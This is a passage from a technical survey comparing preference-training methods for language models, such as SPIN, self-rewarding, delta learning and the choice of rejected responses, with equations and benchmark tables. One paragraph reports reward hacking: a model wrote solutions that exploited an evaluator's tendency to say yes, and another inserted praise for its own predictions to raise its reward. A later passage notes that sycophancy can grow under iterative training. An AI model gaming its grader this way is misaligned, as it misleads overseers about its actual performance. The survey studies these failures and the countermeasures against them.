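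So SPIN comes to rest at the demonstration data and cannot in principle end up better than the data. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed target "inherently imposes a ceiling" on performance. The ideal path towards it follows from the formula for pairs written by two models, with the dataset in place of the chosen model:

$$p_{t+1}(y\mid x) \propto p_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}.$$

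If 20% of the dataset's answers and 10% of the model's have some trait, training with $\lambda = 2$ raises the model's share to 14%, 17% and 18% over three rounds, in shrinking steps. With $\lambda = 1$ it reaches 20% in one round. Smaller values overshoot. With $\lambda = 0.5$ the share jumps to 36%, then falls back to 10% in the next round because the trait is now more common among the rejected answers than in the dataset. In this idealized arithmetic, the model's share converges to the dataset's only if $\lambda$ is above 0.5. Chen and colleagues used 0.1 for all but the last round, so their runs must have been stable because training stopped far short of the optimum.

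### What SPIN gained

SPIN started from a 7-billion-parameter model that had undergone supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat200k, a set of 200,000 conversations, and used 50,000 of the prompts. The Open LLM Leaderboard averaged scores on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. MT-Bench uses a judge model to rate conversations on a ten-point scale.

| Round | Leaderboard average | Gain | MT-Bench | Gain |
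|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 58.14 | | 5.94 | |
| 1 | 60.80 | 2.66 | 6.46 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 62.12 | 1.32 | 6.65 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 62.97 | 0.85 | 6.78 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 63.16 | 0.19 | | |

SPIN's result was notable in early 2024 because its average score was higher than those of two alternatives. Another pass of ordinary SFT over the same data lowered the average to 57.23, and DPO on 62,000 new pairs graded by GPT-4 reached 61.31. Most of SPIN's gain came from two tests, one of grade-school mathematics (26.8 to 39.0) and one of resistance to common misconceptions (43.7 to 54.9). Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a point.

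The shrinking gains fit the theorem, but the researchers also cut the learning rate to a fifth for the last two rounds and raised $\lambda$ to 5 for the last one, which would have slowed progress anyway. DPO on the GPT-4-graded pairs, applied after the fourth round, raised the average again to 64.05. This is better evidence that the model had little left to learn from the dataset, since it suggests the model could still improve when given new information.

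Chen and colleagues describe the chosen responses as human-annotated data, but they came from UltraChat, a set of dialogues generated with OpenAI's Turbo models. A commercial chatbot therefore wrote the chosen responses, the student's previous version wrote the rejected ones, and the student could at best learn to match the chatbot's writing.

One of their examples suggests that the student copies the opening of the dataset's answers before it copies the rest. The prompt asks how economic growth in Horsham, an English town, compares with that of its neighbours. The dataset's answer consists of a disclaimer about having no access to current figures and advice on where to find them. After three rounds, the model opened with nearly the same disclaimer and then forecast growth of 2.3% a year, which it attributed to a 2019 PwC report.

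### Playing against several past versions

Later researchers had less success with SPIN. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, ran it from the same starting model and tested the model after each round on ten benchmarks. The average score rose from 38.56 to 41.14 after three rounds, then fell to 40.62 after five. Plain SFT on the full 200,000 conversations reached 42.01.

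They trace the instability to the loss. If the model's answer matches the dataset's word for word, the two log-ratios cancel, so the loss is constant and every policy minimizes it. When only the distributions match, the convexity argument still applies and the loss favours leaving the model unchanged, although individual pairs keep pushing it in random directions. Their second, more practical complaint is that SPIN's implicit reward measures how far an answer's probability has moved since the last version, while what the model writes depends on the probability itself. In nearly half of the training pairs they examined, the chosen answer had the higher reward but was still less probable than the rejected one.

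Their remedy, T-SPIN, drops the reference model and adds the initial model's answer $y_0$ as a third and lowest grade:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(\alpha\log p_\theta(y\mid x) - \alpha\log p_\theta(y'\mid x)\big) + \beta\,\ell\big(\alpha\log p_\theta(y'\mid x) - \alpha\log p_\theta(y_0\mid x)\big)\big].$$

The second term ranks the model's own checkpoints in time order, as Brown and colleagues did with their simulated robots. T-SPIN improved in every round after the first and reached 43.47 after five, compared with 41.79 for a version without the third grade. But this term keeps rewarding any kind of distance from the initial model even when the model matches the data, so SPIN's theorem no longer determines where training stops.

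Game researchers keep old opponents for a different reason. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an agent that always plays its latest copy tends to overfit to that opponent and forget how to beat earlier ones, so trainers often draw opponents from a pool. *Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to SPIN. Its method, TPAW, takes rejected answers from the three latest versions and computes the loss three times, using each version in turn as the reference. For each pair of dataset and rejected answers, TPAW gives the most weight to the reference that separates the two worst. If the model being trained gives a dataset answer a lower probability than a reference does, that answer's term in the loss counts six times as much.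 This counters DPO's tendency to lower the probabilities of both answers.

On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the best round of TPAW averaged 66.14 on the leaderboard, against 64.88 for the best round of SPIN and 63.93 for the SFT model. On a harder successor of that leaderboard, the scores were 20.84, 19.68 and 17.69. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, TPAW led SPIN by only 0.15 points on the first leaderboard and 0.48 on the second. Using more than three earlier versions as opponents made the results slightly worse, probably because the oldest ones supplied weak comparisons. Li and colleagues note that the quality of the SFT dataset limits the method. Extra opponents can help the model approach the dataset's answers more smoothly, but they don't provide examples of better answers.

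### When the model grades itself

Self-rewarding training, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses no reference answers. The model writes several answers to a prompt and grades them using a written scoring guide. The answers it grades highest and lowest become a preference pair for DPO, and the resulting model writes and grades the answers in the next round. Since the chosen answers improve along with the model, the quality of a fixed dataset does not limit training.

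The problem is that the rejected answers improve too. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 ordinary examples and about 1,900 examples of grading. They then ran four rounds of training, and in each round the model wrote seven answers per prompt and graded them on a five-point scale. GPT-4o-mini scored the resulting pairs as an independent check, and the gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank ninefold over the run.

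The gradient of the DPO loss for a single pair explains why that matters:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\hat r)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big),$$

where $\hat r$ is the difference between the implicit rewards of the two answers. Wang and colleagues prove that the size of the last bracket is at most a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the two answers. If the answers are nearly paraphrases of each other, the pushes up and down nearly cancel. The labels probably get less reliable as well, since a grading error that would be harmless across a wide gap can reverse a narrow one.

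Temporal Self-Rewarding builds each preference pair from answers by different versions of the model. First, the current model grades seven of its own answers and seven by the initial SFT model. The best of its own answers becomes the chosen answer, and the lowest-scoring of all fourteen becomes the rejected one. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers. If the current model scores one of these above the chosen answer, that answer takes its place. Finally, the current model trains on the updated pairs.

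The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4o judges each answer against one from a version of GPT-4. The SFT model won 5.96% of the time. A full temporal round trains two models, so two such rounds take about as much compute as four rounds of the other methods.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 5.28 | 4.72 | 4.72 | 6.83 |
| Self-rewarding | 10.99 | 15.71 | 17.08 | 19.69 |
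| Temporal, past model only | 11.61 | 19.69 | 27.20 | 29.06 |
| Temporal, past and future | 19.07 | 29.44 | | |

The temporal method scores 29.44 against 19.69 for ordinary self-rewarding. Nearly all of that advantage comes from the old model, since four rounds without the future model still reach 29.06. Answers also got longer, by 42% under ordinary self-rewarding and 56% under the temporal method, but a length-corrected score still favours the temporal method by 27.94 to 19.92. The benefit varies a good deal between models. The win rate nearly doubled for Qwen2.5 7B, from 18.14 to 35.90, but rose only from 32.91 to 33.66 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

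SPIN did worse than the SFT model without further training in its first three rounds and slightly better in the fourth. On Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult prompts, it scored 3.5 to 4.7 across the four rounds, compared with 6.3 for the SFT model. The experiment differed from the original SPIN experiment in using about 5,000 prompts per round instead of 50,000 and in taking its answers from other datasets. Wang and colleagues attribute SPIN's weakness to its fixed chosen answers. Fixed answers can explain why the model didn't improve, but they can explain a decline only if they were on average worse than what the model already wrote.

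### What each round adds

Ordinary self-rewarding brings in new prompts but no new answers or labels from outside. Any improvement must come from the model's ability to recognize a good answer more reliably than it writes one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this into a measurable quantity. Let $J(f)$ be the average quality of the answers by a model $f$, and let $f[w_g]$ be the same answers after a verifier $g$ has filtered or reweighted them. The generation-verification gap is

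$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f[w_g]) - J(f).$$

In self-improvement, $f$ and $g$ are the same model. If the trained model's average quality is within $\varepsilon$ of that of the filtered answers, one round of training raises the model's average quality by at least the gap minus $\varepsilon$.

Song and colleagues had base models from several families write 128 answers to each question and judge every one. Filtering the answers by these judgments barely improved the smallest models' accuracy on mathematics problems, even where they solved a fair share of them, but it did help larger models. When one model judged another's answers, the gain grew with the ability of the judge and shrank with that of the model writing the answers, whose remaining mistakes were harder to spot. On 4-by-4 sudoku, where checking is much easier than solving, only models of about 70 billion parameters gained substantially.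 Filtering raised the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2's accuracy from about 9% to 26%.

When the process was repeated with Qwen1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for every size. Some of the apparent first-round progress in the two smaller models came from learning to put answers in the format that the scoring program required, rather than from the gap.

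Factual questions left almost no room for improvement, because a model that doesn't know a fact usually can't recognize the correct answer either. On Natural Questions, a set of trivia questions, the gap stayed below one percentage point for every Qwen2 model, including the largest, which answered 41% correctly.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, complicate this. They taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a fictitious disease, and tested them throughout training. The models could verify a fact before they could produce it, and when training moved on to unrelated material, they kept the ability to verify it for longer. So models can verify facts they can't produce, but often only for a while. The main test was also easier than self-improvement, where a model has to reject its own mistakes, which are by definition answers it finds plausible.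 When the researchers then taught the models a new answer to an old question, the models produced the new answer but still accepted both as correct, so a model used as a judge at that point would not reject the outdated one.

The initial model in Temporal Self-Rewarding supplies contrast, but the evidence that the later model is better comes from the same judge that guided its training. A better judge does add new information. When Wang and colleagues replaced self-grading with a separate 13-billion-parameter grading model, both ordinary and temporal self-rewarding improved markedly. A separate 6-billion-parameter grader did about as well as self-grading.

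### Higher scores and fewer kinds of answer

Song and colleagues also measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is correct. Over the rounds, it rose for small $k$ and fell for large $k$. The models got more questions right on the first attempt, but they also failed more questions even after many attempts. Song and colleagues suspect that the models failed to recognize rare correct answers, so training removed them.

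A weak judge cannot be the whole explanation, because gains also level off when answers are marked against an answer key. In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters for several rounds on the models' own answers, marked against known solutions. They compared SFT on the correct answers, DPO on pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, and an alternation of the two. All three methods raised first-attempt accuracy. For example, the alternating method raised Mistral 7B's accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 61.8% to 72.8%. After four or five rounds, the gains levelled off or turned slightly negative.

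When Mistral's first fine-tuned version was given up to 64 attempts at each problem that the model later learned to solve, it solved nearly all of them. That is weak evidence on a multiple-choice test, where the model can guess the right answer, but the result also held for mathematics and programming. The later training had mostly made the model better at picking answers it could already produce.

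Meanwhile the answers became more alike in wording, meaning and equations, whether they were correct or not. Wu and colleagues also took the models trained on grade-school problems and tested them on algebra questions at five levels of difficulty. SFT and the alternating method reduced overall accuracy on these questions. DPO increased it, but the gain came from the easier questions, and the relative gap between the easiest and hardest levels widened.

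### Errors that the judge accepts

Suppose that a model answers some question correctly 60% of the time. Another 20% of its answers contain a slip that it notices when it grades them, and the last 20% rest on a misconception that it still holds when grading, so it accepts them. It discards the answers with slips and trains on the rest. Now 75% of its answers are correct, up from 60%, and 25% contain the misconception, up from 20%. In the next round the model finds nothing to reject, so the gap between its unfiltered and filtered accuracy is zero and the misconception stays.

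If the judge prefers the error, every round makes it worse. A majority vote among the model's own answers is a simple judge that can do this. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports that on three test sets the most frequent answer was right more often than a single answer, which makes the vote a useful training signal. But when the most frequent answer is wrong, the vote rewards it. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had to answer 64 ten-option questions with one letter each and was rewarded for agreeing with itself. It mostly settled on the same letter for all the questions. It then agreed with itself almost perfectly, but its answers no longer depended on the question.

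A model can learn during training to exploit weaknesses in a judge that reads its whole answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model earned reward by answering evaluation questions about its own solutions. Accuracy rose at first, but much later in training it dropped sharply while the reward kept rising, apparently because the model had learned to write solutions that exploited the evaluator's tendency to answer yes. Including the true answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a similar failure in a model that predicts how software will respond to an agent's actions. The model learned to insert praise for its own predictions, and the developers countered this by basing part of the reward on a mechanical check.

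Taking the rejected answers from a past version can also reinforce traits that the judge doesn't reward. In ordinary self-rewarding, both answers in a pair come from the same model, so a trait that doesn't affect the judge's scores is about equally common among chosen and rejected answers, and training doesn't push it either way. When the rejected answers come from the initial model instead, any such trait that has become more common since the start will also be more common among the chosen answers, and DPO will increase it further.

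Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested a pure form of this arrangement. They first trained a mild trait into a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical tone. In each later round the latest version wrote the chosen answers and the initial model wrote the rejected ones, with no judge at all. The ideal optimum, with the latest version as reference, is

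$$p_{t+1}(y\mid x) \propto p_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_t(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

SPIN's formula moves the model towards a fixed target, but here the target moves away as the model approaches it. Suppose a trait appears in 10% of the initial model's answers and 20% of the second version's. With $\beta = 1$, the next three rounds raise this to 36%, 74% and 99%. If each round instead starts from the initial model and uses it as the reference, the trait stays at 20% with the same $\beta$.

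The experiments followed this pattern. When each round continued from the last, both traits grew under a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme. The answers mostly remained coherent according to GPT-4o-mini, although sentences became much shorter. When Roe and colleagues restarted from the initial model in every round, the growth mostly disappeared. The formula predicts some growth even with restarts if $\beta$ is below one, but real training falls well short of the ideal optimum. Simple imitation of the previous version rarely strengthened a trait, doing so in 12 of 270 runs on free-form documents.

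These experiments used small models and twelve test questions per trait. A real judge would presumably start to mark down an assistant that talks about lucky stars in every reply, but it might not mark down one that is a little too agreeable. Roe and colleagues name sycophancy as the trait most likely to grow this way. Restarting each round is an easy way to protect against this, but it also holds back wanted traits, so it probably gives up some of the intended improvement.

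## Can the outputs of two weak models improve a stronger one?

In self-rewarding training, the chosen answers are the best the student can currently write. Geng and colleagues' delta learning hypothesis is that a student can improve even when the chosen answers are worse than its own, as long as the rejected answers are worse still.

Let $\mu(x,y)$ be the quality of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $M$ be the model in training. The hypothesis is that there are natural preference pairs, with $\mu(x,y_c) > \mu(x,y_r)$, that meet two conditions:

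1. The chosen response is no better than what $M$ already writes, so supervised fine-tuning on it makes $M$ worse or at best doesn't help.
2. Preference training on the pair improves $M$ beyond the quality of the chosen response.

The delta is the quality gap between the two responses. The hypothesis claims only that such pairs exist. For it to be useful to developers, the pairs must also be common and easy to recognize in advance. Geng and colleagues prove that most pairs of unequal teachers would work for a simple classifier, a result discussed in the next section, but the evidence for language models is experimental.

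### Three small tests

The first experiment used UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 had ranked responses by many models. Geng and colleagues discarded every response by a model rated above 1100 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers. The best remaining model, Vicuna-33B, was rated 1091. They trained two higher-rated Llama models on the remaining data, once with SFT on the chosen responses and once with DPO on the preference pairs. The scores are averages over eight tests.

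| Student | Before | SFT on chosen responses | DPO on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

Training the larger student to imitate the weak models' responses lowered its score by nearly eight points, while training it on the same responses paired with worse ones raised its score slightly. However, GPT-4 chose the better response in each pair, so the labels contained information that the weak models did not supply.

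The second test defined quality as the number of bold section headings in a response. When asked to include bold sections, Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 on average. The researchers trained it on about 16,000 examples with fixed numbers of headings.

| Training | Headings in chosen response | Headings in rejected response | Headings written afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 | | 24.6 |
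| SFT | 3 | | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate examples with three headings lowered the number of headings it wrote, but training it on those examples paired with two-heading ones raised the number enormously. The model trained on pairs extrapolated to an absurd degree, and in a sample response about graph theory it bolded almost every word separately.

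All the responses in the data had two or three headings, so nothing in it ranks a response with ten headings against one with eighty, and the ratio $p_C/p_R$ is undefined for both. The network generalized from "three is better than two" to "more is better", and only the drift penalty and the length of training limited how far it went. That would be welcome for a trait such as correctness, but headings, caution and detail are useful only in moderation. Comparing two weak models may reveal which direction to move in without revealing the point at which more becomes too much.

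The third test used no judge. Llama 3.1 8B and a related 3-billion-parameter model answered the same 50,000 prompts. The 8B model was then trained with DPO to prefer its own answers to the smaller model's, so no chosen answer was better than what it could already write. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3, with gains on seven of eight benchmarks. SFT on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. The 0.4-point gain means little by itself. The 1.1-point difference between the correct and reversed labels is better evidence that the direction of the comparison matters.

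The student has nothing better to move towards, so it only moves further from its sibling. The ideal optimum follows the same formula as the runaway traits in Roe and colleagues' experiments, with a smaller model in place of the initial one. Under this formula, any trait more common in the 8B model than in the 3B model should become more common still, whether or not it relates to quality.

### Replacing GPT-4o with model size

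For a realistic test, Geng and colleagues started with the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after SFT. Its developers had made their preference data by collecting responses from strong models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, and having GPT-4o pick the best one for each prompt. Geng and colleagues kept the starting checkpoint and the prompts, but had one small model write all the chosen responses and the next smaller model of the same family write all the rejected ones. When a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen responses, generating the data took about 6% of the original computation. GPT-4o rated these chosen responses 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.44 for those in the original data.

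| Preference data | Chosen model's own average | Student's average |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | | 63.0 |

The best weak pair matched the original data on eleven tests. Its 0.4-point lead is not meaningful, since both teams reported the best of several training runs. The same Qwen pair raised OLMo 2 7B from 50.0 to 55.0, while that model's official preference data raised it to 54.8. With SimPO, a relative of DPO that uses no reference model, the pair also raised the Tülu student to 62.4. The safety results, described in a later section, were less favourable.

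Qwen 2.5 3B is about as good as the student on average but far better at mathematics. It scores 63.1 on MATH, a set of competition problems, where the student rose from 31.2 to 42.6. Some of the gain may therefore be ordinary learning from a better teacher. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model allows a cleaner comparison because it was worse than the student on nine of the eleven tests, and the student still improved on eight of those nine. But about 40% of the total gain came from MATH, the only test on which this Qwen model was better than the student.

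The size rule also compared well with using GPT-4o as a judge. GPT-4o's labels differed from the rule's on about a fifth of the pairs from the best dataset, but training on them gave 62.9, slightly less than the 63.4 from the size rule. Geng and colleagues attribute the shortfall to length. Judges tend to favour longer answers, the answers from the student trained on GPT-4o's labels were about 200 characters longer, and AlpacaEval 2 penalizes length. The size rule doesn't use the text, so it can't favour longer answers as such, although it does pass on any difference in length between the two models' answers.

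GPT-4o makes mistakes too, so agreement with it does not show that a label is correct. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared size labels with answer keys. In roughly a fifth of the pairs, exactly one of the two responses matched the key. Among these, the larger model's response was correct 85% to 89% of the time on questions that required searching for documents, but only about 66% of the time on grade-school mathematics. As described below, pairs with one wrong label in three still improved the students trained on them. This was evidently because the correct labels pushed the students in a consistent direction and the wrong ones did not.

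### How large the gap has to be

Geng and colleagues then made preference data from all 21 pairs of the seven Qwen 2.5 models, always using the larger model's response as the chosen one. To estimate the average quality gap for each pair, they had GPT-4o rate 10,000 responses from each model on a five-point scale. The Tülu student's score after training rose with the gap up to about 0.55 points and then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data fit the same curve. Both datasets had gaps beyond the point where a larger gap stops helping, which may explain why much weaker responses could match the original data.

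The quality of the chosen responses mattered less. The gains from DPO were smaller when the chosen model was much weaker than the student, but they stopped growing once the chosen model was about as good as the student. SFT helped only when the chosen model was stronger than the student, and it helped more the stronger that model was. DPO with chosen responses from the 3-billion-parameter model beat SFT on responses from the 72-billion-parameter model. That comparison somewhat favours DPO, because the student had already gone through SFT on strong data and had less to gain from imitation.

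These results don't fit well with Pan and colleagues' view that a model can't be expected to end up much better than the chosen responses it trains on. In the weakest Qwen pair, the model that wrote the chosen responses averaged 45.8, and the student that learned from them improved from 57.2 to 59.3.

### When both probabilities fall

Only two of the 21 pairs made the student worse, and both included the 72-billion-parameter model, once with the 32-billion model and once with the 14-billion one.

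The probabilities of both responses can fall, as they did there, because the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Write $g_c$ and $g_r$ for the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and the rejected response. A small training step moves the parameters in the direction $g_c - g_r$. To first order, with $\varepsilon > 0$ for the size of the step, it changes the log-probabilities by

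$$\Delta\log\pi(y_c\mid x) = \varepsilon\left(\lVert g_c\rVert^2 - g_c\cdot g_r\right), \qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_r\mid x) = \varepsilon\left(g_c\cdot g_r - \lVert g_r\rVert^2\right).$$

The first change minus the second is $\varepsilon\lVert g_c-g_r\rVert^2$, which is never negative, so the step never narrows the margin. But the chosen response becomes less probable whenever $g_c\cdot g_r$ exceeds $\lVert g_c\rVert^2$. For example, with $\lVert g_c\rVert^2 = 1$, $g_c\cdot g_r = 1.5$ and $\lVert g_r\rVert^2 = 4$, the chosen response falls by $0.5\varepsilon$ and the rejected one by $2.5\varepsilon$. The two responses are similar enough that pushing against the rejected one also lowers the probability of the chosen one. The lost probability goes to responses outside the pair, which nobody has compared.

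Geng and colleagues suggest that this is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the student's own, because training then suppresses good behaviour. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the 32-billion and 14-billion-parameter models are also both much stronger than the student, and pairing them did no harm. A larger gap between the two models can't explain the difference, since their gap must have been smaller than the one between the 72-billion and 14-billion-parameter models. Geng and colleagues leave open which other properties of a pair matter. Curci and colleagues later found average gains close to zero when they trained small students on fixed pairs of Qwen3 models, as described in a later section.

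### Olmo 3 and other released models

The Allen Institute for AI, where several of Geng's co-authors work, used delta learning to train Olmo 3. Its reasoning model had already gone through SFT on more than two million examples, many of them long solutions written by other reasoning models. In the preference stage that followed, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones. Ettinger and colleagues picked such a weak model for the rejected responses to widen the gap between the two. They ranked responses by which model wrote them, rather than using a judge, partly because few models had publicly available reasoning at the time, so there was no large pool of responses to choose from.

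They compared two uses of the same data on a development version of the 7-billion-parameter model. The averages cover ten tests, four of which are shown.

| | Average | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench (programming) | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen model, Qwen3 32B | 83.2 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 88.8 | 87.4 |
| Rejected model, Qwen3 0.6B | 35.1 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 55.8 | 62.3 |
| Student after SFT | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 76.1 | 79.7 |
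| More SFT, on the chosen responses | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 72.6 | 76.0 |
| DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.5 | 75.2 |

The chosen model scored 13 points above the student, so this was not a case of two weak models improving a stronger one. As in such cases, though, imitating the chosen responses made the student worse on every test. Ettinger and colleagues conjecture that, even so, the chosen model's responses were poorer than those the student had already learned from. One reason may be that the developers had filtered many of the programming and instruction-following examples in the SFT data for correctness, but not the chosen responses in the preference data.

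A student doesn't always improve on a test where the chosen model outscores the rejected one. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, the chosen model scored 25 points higher than the rejected one, yet DPO lowered the student's score by 4.5 points. DPO also lowered the final models' IFEval scores, but reinforcement learning later more than made up the loss.

Ettinger and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on the 7-billion-parameter model with and without the preference stage to see what that stage contributed to the whole process. Each figure comes from a single evaluation run.

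| Stages | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT and DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT and RL | 71.9 |
| SFT, DPO and RL | 74.1 |

DPO added 2.6 points before reinforcement learning, and 2.2 remained afterwards. It also raised the chance of solving an AIME problem at least once in up to 32 attempts. In Song and colleagues' experiments, self-improvement lowered that chance when the number of attempts was large. The weak rejected responses, or the strong chosen ones, apparently helped the student solve problems it had rarely or never solved before.

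The final 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's LiveCodeBench score rose from 75.8 to 81.9 with DPO and then to 83.5 with reinforcement learning, so most of the gain came from the preference stage. The version of Olmo 3 that answers without long reasoning gained more from its preference stage, with MATH rising from 74.4 to 86.6 at 32 billion parameters. But that gain can't be attributed entirely to the size rule, because the preference data combined pairs ranked by model size with pairs ranked by a judge, and Ettinger and colleagues found the two kinds complementary.

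Hugging Face's SmolLM3, also from 2025, seems to have used such pairs before Olmo 3. *KORMo* (2025), a report on an open Korean reasoning model, credits SmolLM3 with the strategy of choosing the larger model's output and rejecting the smaller one's. The KORMo team used this strategy to build pairs from the outputs of five Qwen3 models on 100,000 prompts, but did not have enough GPUs to train on them. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes a different approach, in which the current model writes two responses to each prompt and a reward model ranks them. Mistral's developers found that this improved agreement with human preferences significantly more than DPO on a fixed dataset.

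### Whose mistakes should the student reject?

A developer with good chosen responses still has to decide where to get the rejected ones. SPIN and several methods for distilling a strong model into a smaller one take them from the student, on the theory that a student most needs to unlearn its own mistakes. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this theory in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* with Qwen 2.5 students of four sizes.

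The students first learned from about 76,000 correct programs by GPT-4o. They then trained with DPO on 24,000 other problems, each with a correct GPT-4o program as the chosen response and a program that failed at least one test as the rejected one. All the labels were therefore correct, unlike labels based on model size. Only the source of the failed programs varied. They came from the student, from the original model of the same size before this training, or from smaller models in the same family. The figures are the percentages of programs that passed all tests on 5,000 new problems, averaged over four random samples per problem.

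| Student | Before DPO | More SFT on chosen programs | DPO, student's failures | DPO, original model's failures | DPO, smaller models' failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 55.6 | 56.3 | 52.7 | 54.6 | 57.4–58.5 |
| 14B | 60.2 | 60.9 | 58.2 | 59.6 | 61.6–62.6 |
| 32B | 62.9 | 64.5 | 63.1 | 63.9 | 64.7–65.5 |
| 72B | 65.2 | 65.0 | 65.1 | 65.9 | 66.7–67.5 |

In all 18 combinations, the smaller model supplied better rejected programs than the student did. The smaller models also needed only 1% to 50% of the computation that the original model of the student's size would need. The 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter students would have done better with no DPO at all than with DPO that used their own failures.

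The advantage is smaller on other measures. When the 72-billion-parameter student wrote its most probable program instead of a random sample, it passed 68.3% of the time after training against the original model's failures and 68.1% to 68.6% after training against smaller models' failures. The chance that at least one of four samples passed also differed little for most students. So for the largest student, smaller models' failures mainly made random samples more reliable. On mathematics, where DeepSeek-R1 wrote the chosen responses, training against failures from the best smaller source always beat training against the student's own. But for the 72-billion-parameter student, failures from three of the four smaller Qwen models led to slightly lower MATH-500 scores than its own failures did.

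Cai and colleagues next altered the rejected programs to find out what makes them useful. They replaced some with gibberish of the same length. In another version, they took each rejected program from a different problem and renamed its main function to fit. In a third, they also shuffled the tokens of these programs.

| Rejected text | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, more SFT on chosen programs | 56.3 | 60.9 | 64.5 | 65.0 |
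| Gibberish | 57.4 | 60.9 | 64.5 | 65.2 |
| Failed program for another problem, shuffled | 57.9 | 61.7 | 65.2 | 65.7 |
| Failed program for another problem | 58.6 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 66.4 |
| Failed program for the same problem | 58.5 | 62.6 | 65.5 | 67.5 |

Using gibberish as the rejected response noticeably helped only the smallest of the four students. Jumbled code from the wrong problem helped all four, although it contains no identifiable mistake. Whether the failed program belonged to the problem made no difference for the 7-billion-parameter student, but accounted for about half of the gain over gibberish for the largest. Much of the benefit here therefore came from something general about code by small models, rather than from the student learning to avoid a particular mistake.

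Cai and colleagues suggest that the student's own failures are too close to what it should write. Suppose a task asks for the largest number in a list. A program that returns the smallest number is clearly different from the correct one. But a program that returns either the largest number or zero, whichever is greater, is wrong only when every number is negative, so training the student against it also trains the student against most of the correct solution. Such near misses tend to be more probable under the student's reference model. For every size of student, scores after training were lower when the failed programs came from sources whose programs were more probable under that model.

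That correlation could reflect which model wrote the programs, so the researchers also varied the probability within each source. They sampled eight failed programs per problem and picked either less or more probable ones, keeping only problems where the selected programs passed the same share of tests and had similar lengths. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote the programs, the 14-billion-parameter student reached 63.1% with the less probable ones and 61.9% with the more probable ones. Less probable failures also gave better results for the other sources.

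This fits the algebra of falling probabilities, since a near miss has a gradient similar to that of the correct program. However, neither the probabilities nor the reward margins that Cai and colleagues recorded during training predicted which sources worked best. The general advice to use rejected responses that are on topic but unlike the student's own is better supported than any explanation of why it works. The advice has been tested only with correct chosen responses from much stronger models, so it may not work for pairs in which both responses are weak.

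### Combining several weak pairs

If one pair of weak models supplies a useful direction, several pairs might supply more. Sun and colleagues tried this with Qwen3 8B as the student and pairs of teachers from different model families, such as Llama 3.2 3B over 1B and a 7B DeepSeek-R1 model over a 1.5B one. All the teachers scored below the student. For reasoning, three pairs answered 7,473 grade-school mathematics problems. For search, where the student looks up documents in several steps, four pairs answered 8,000 questions.

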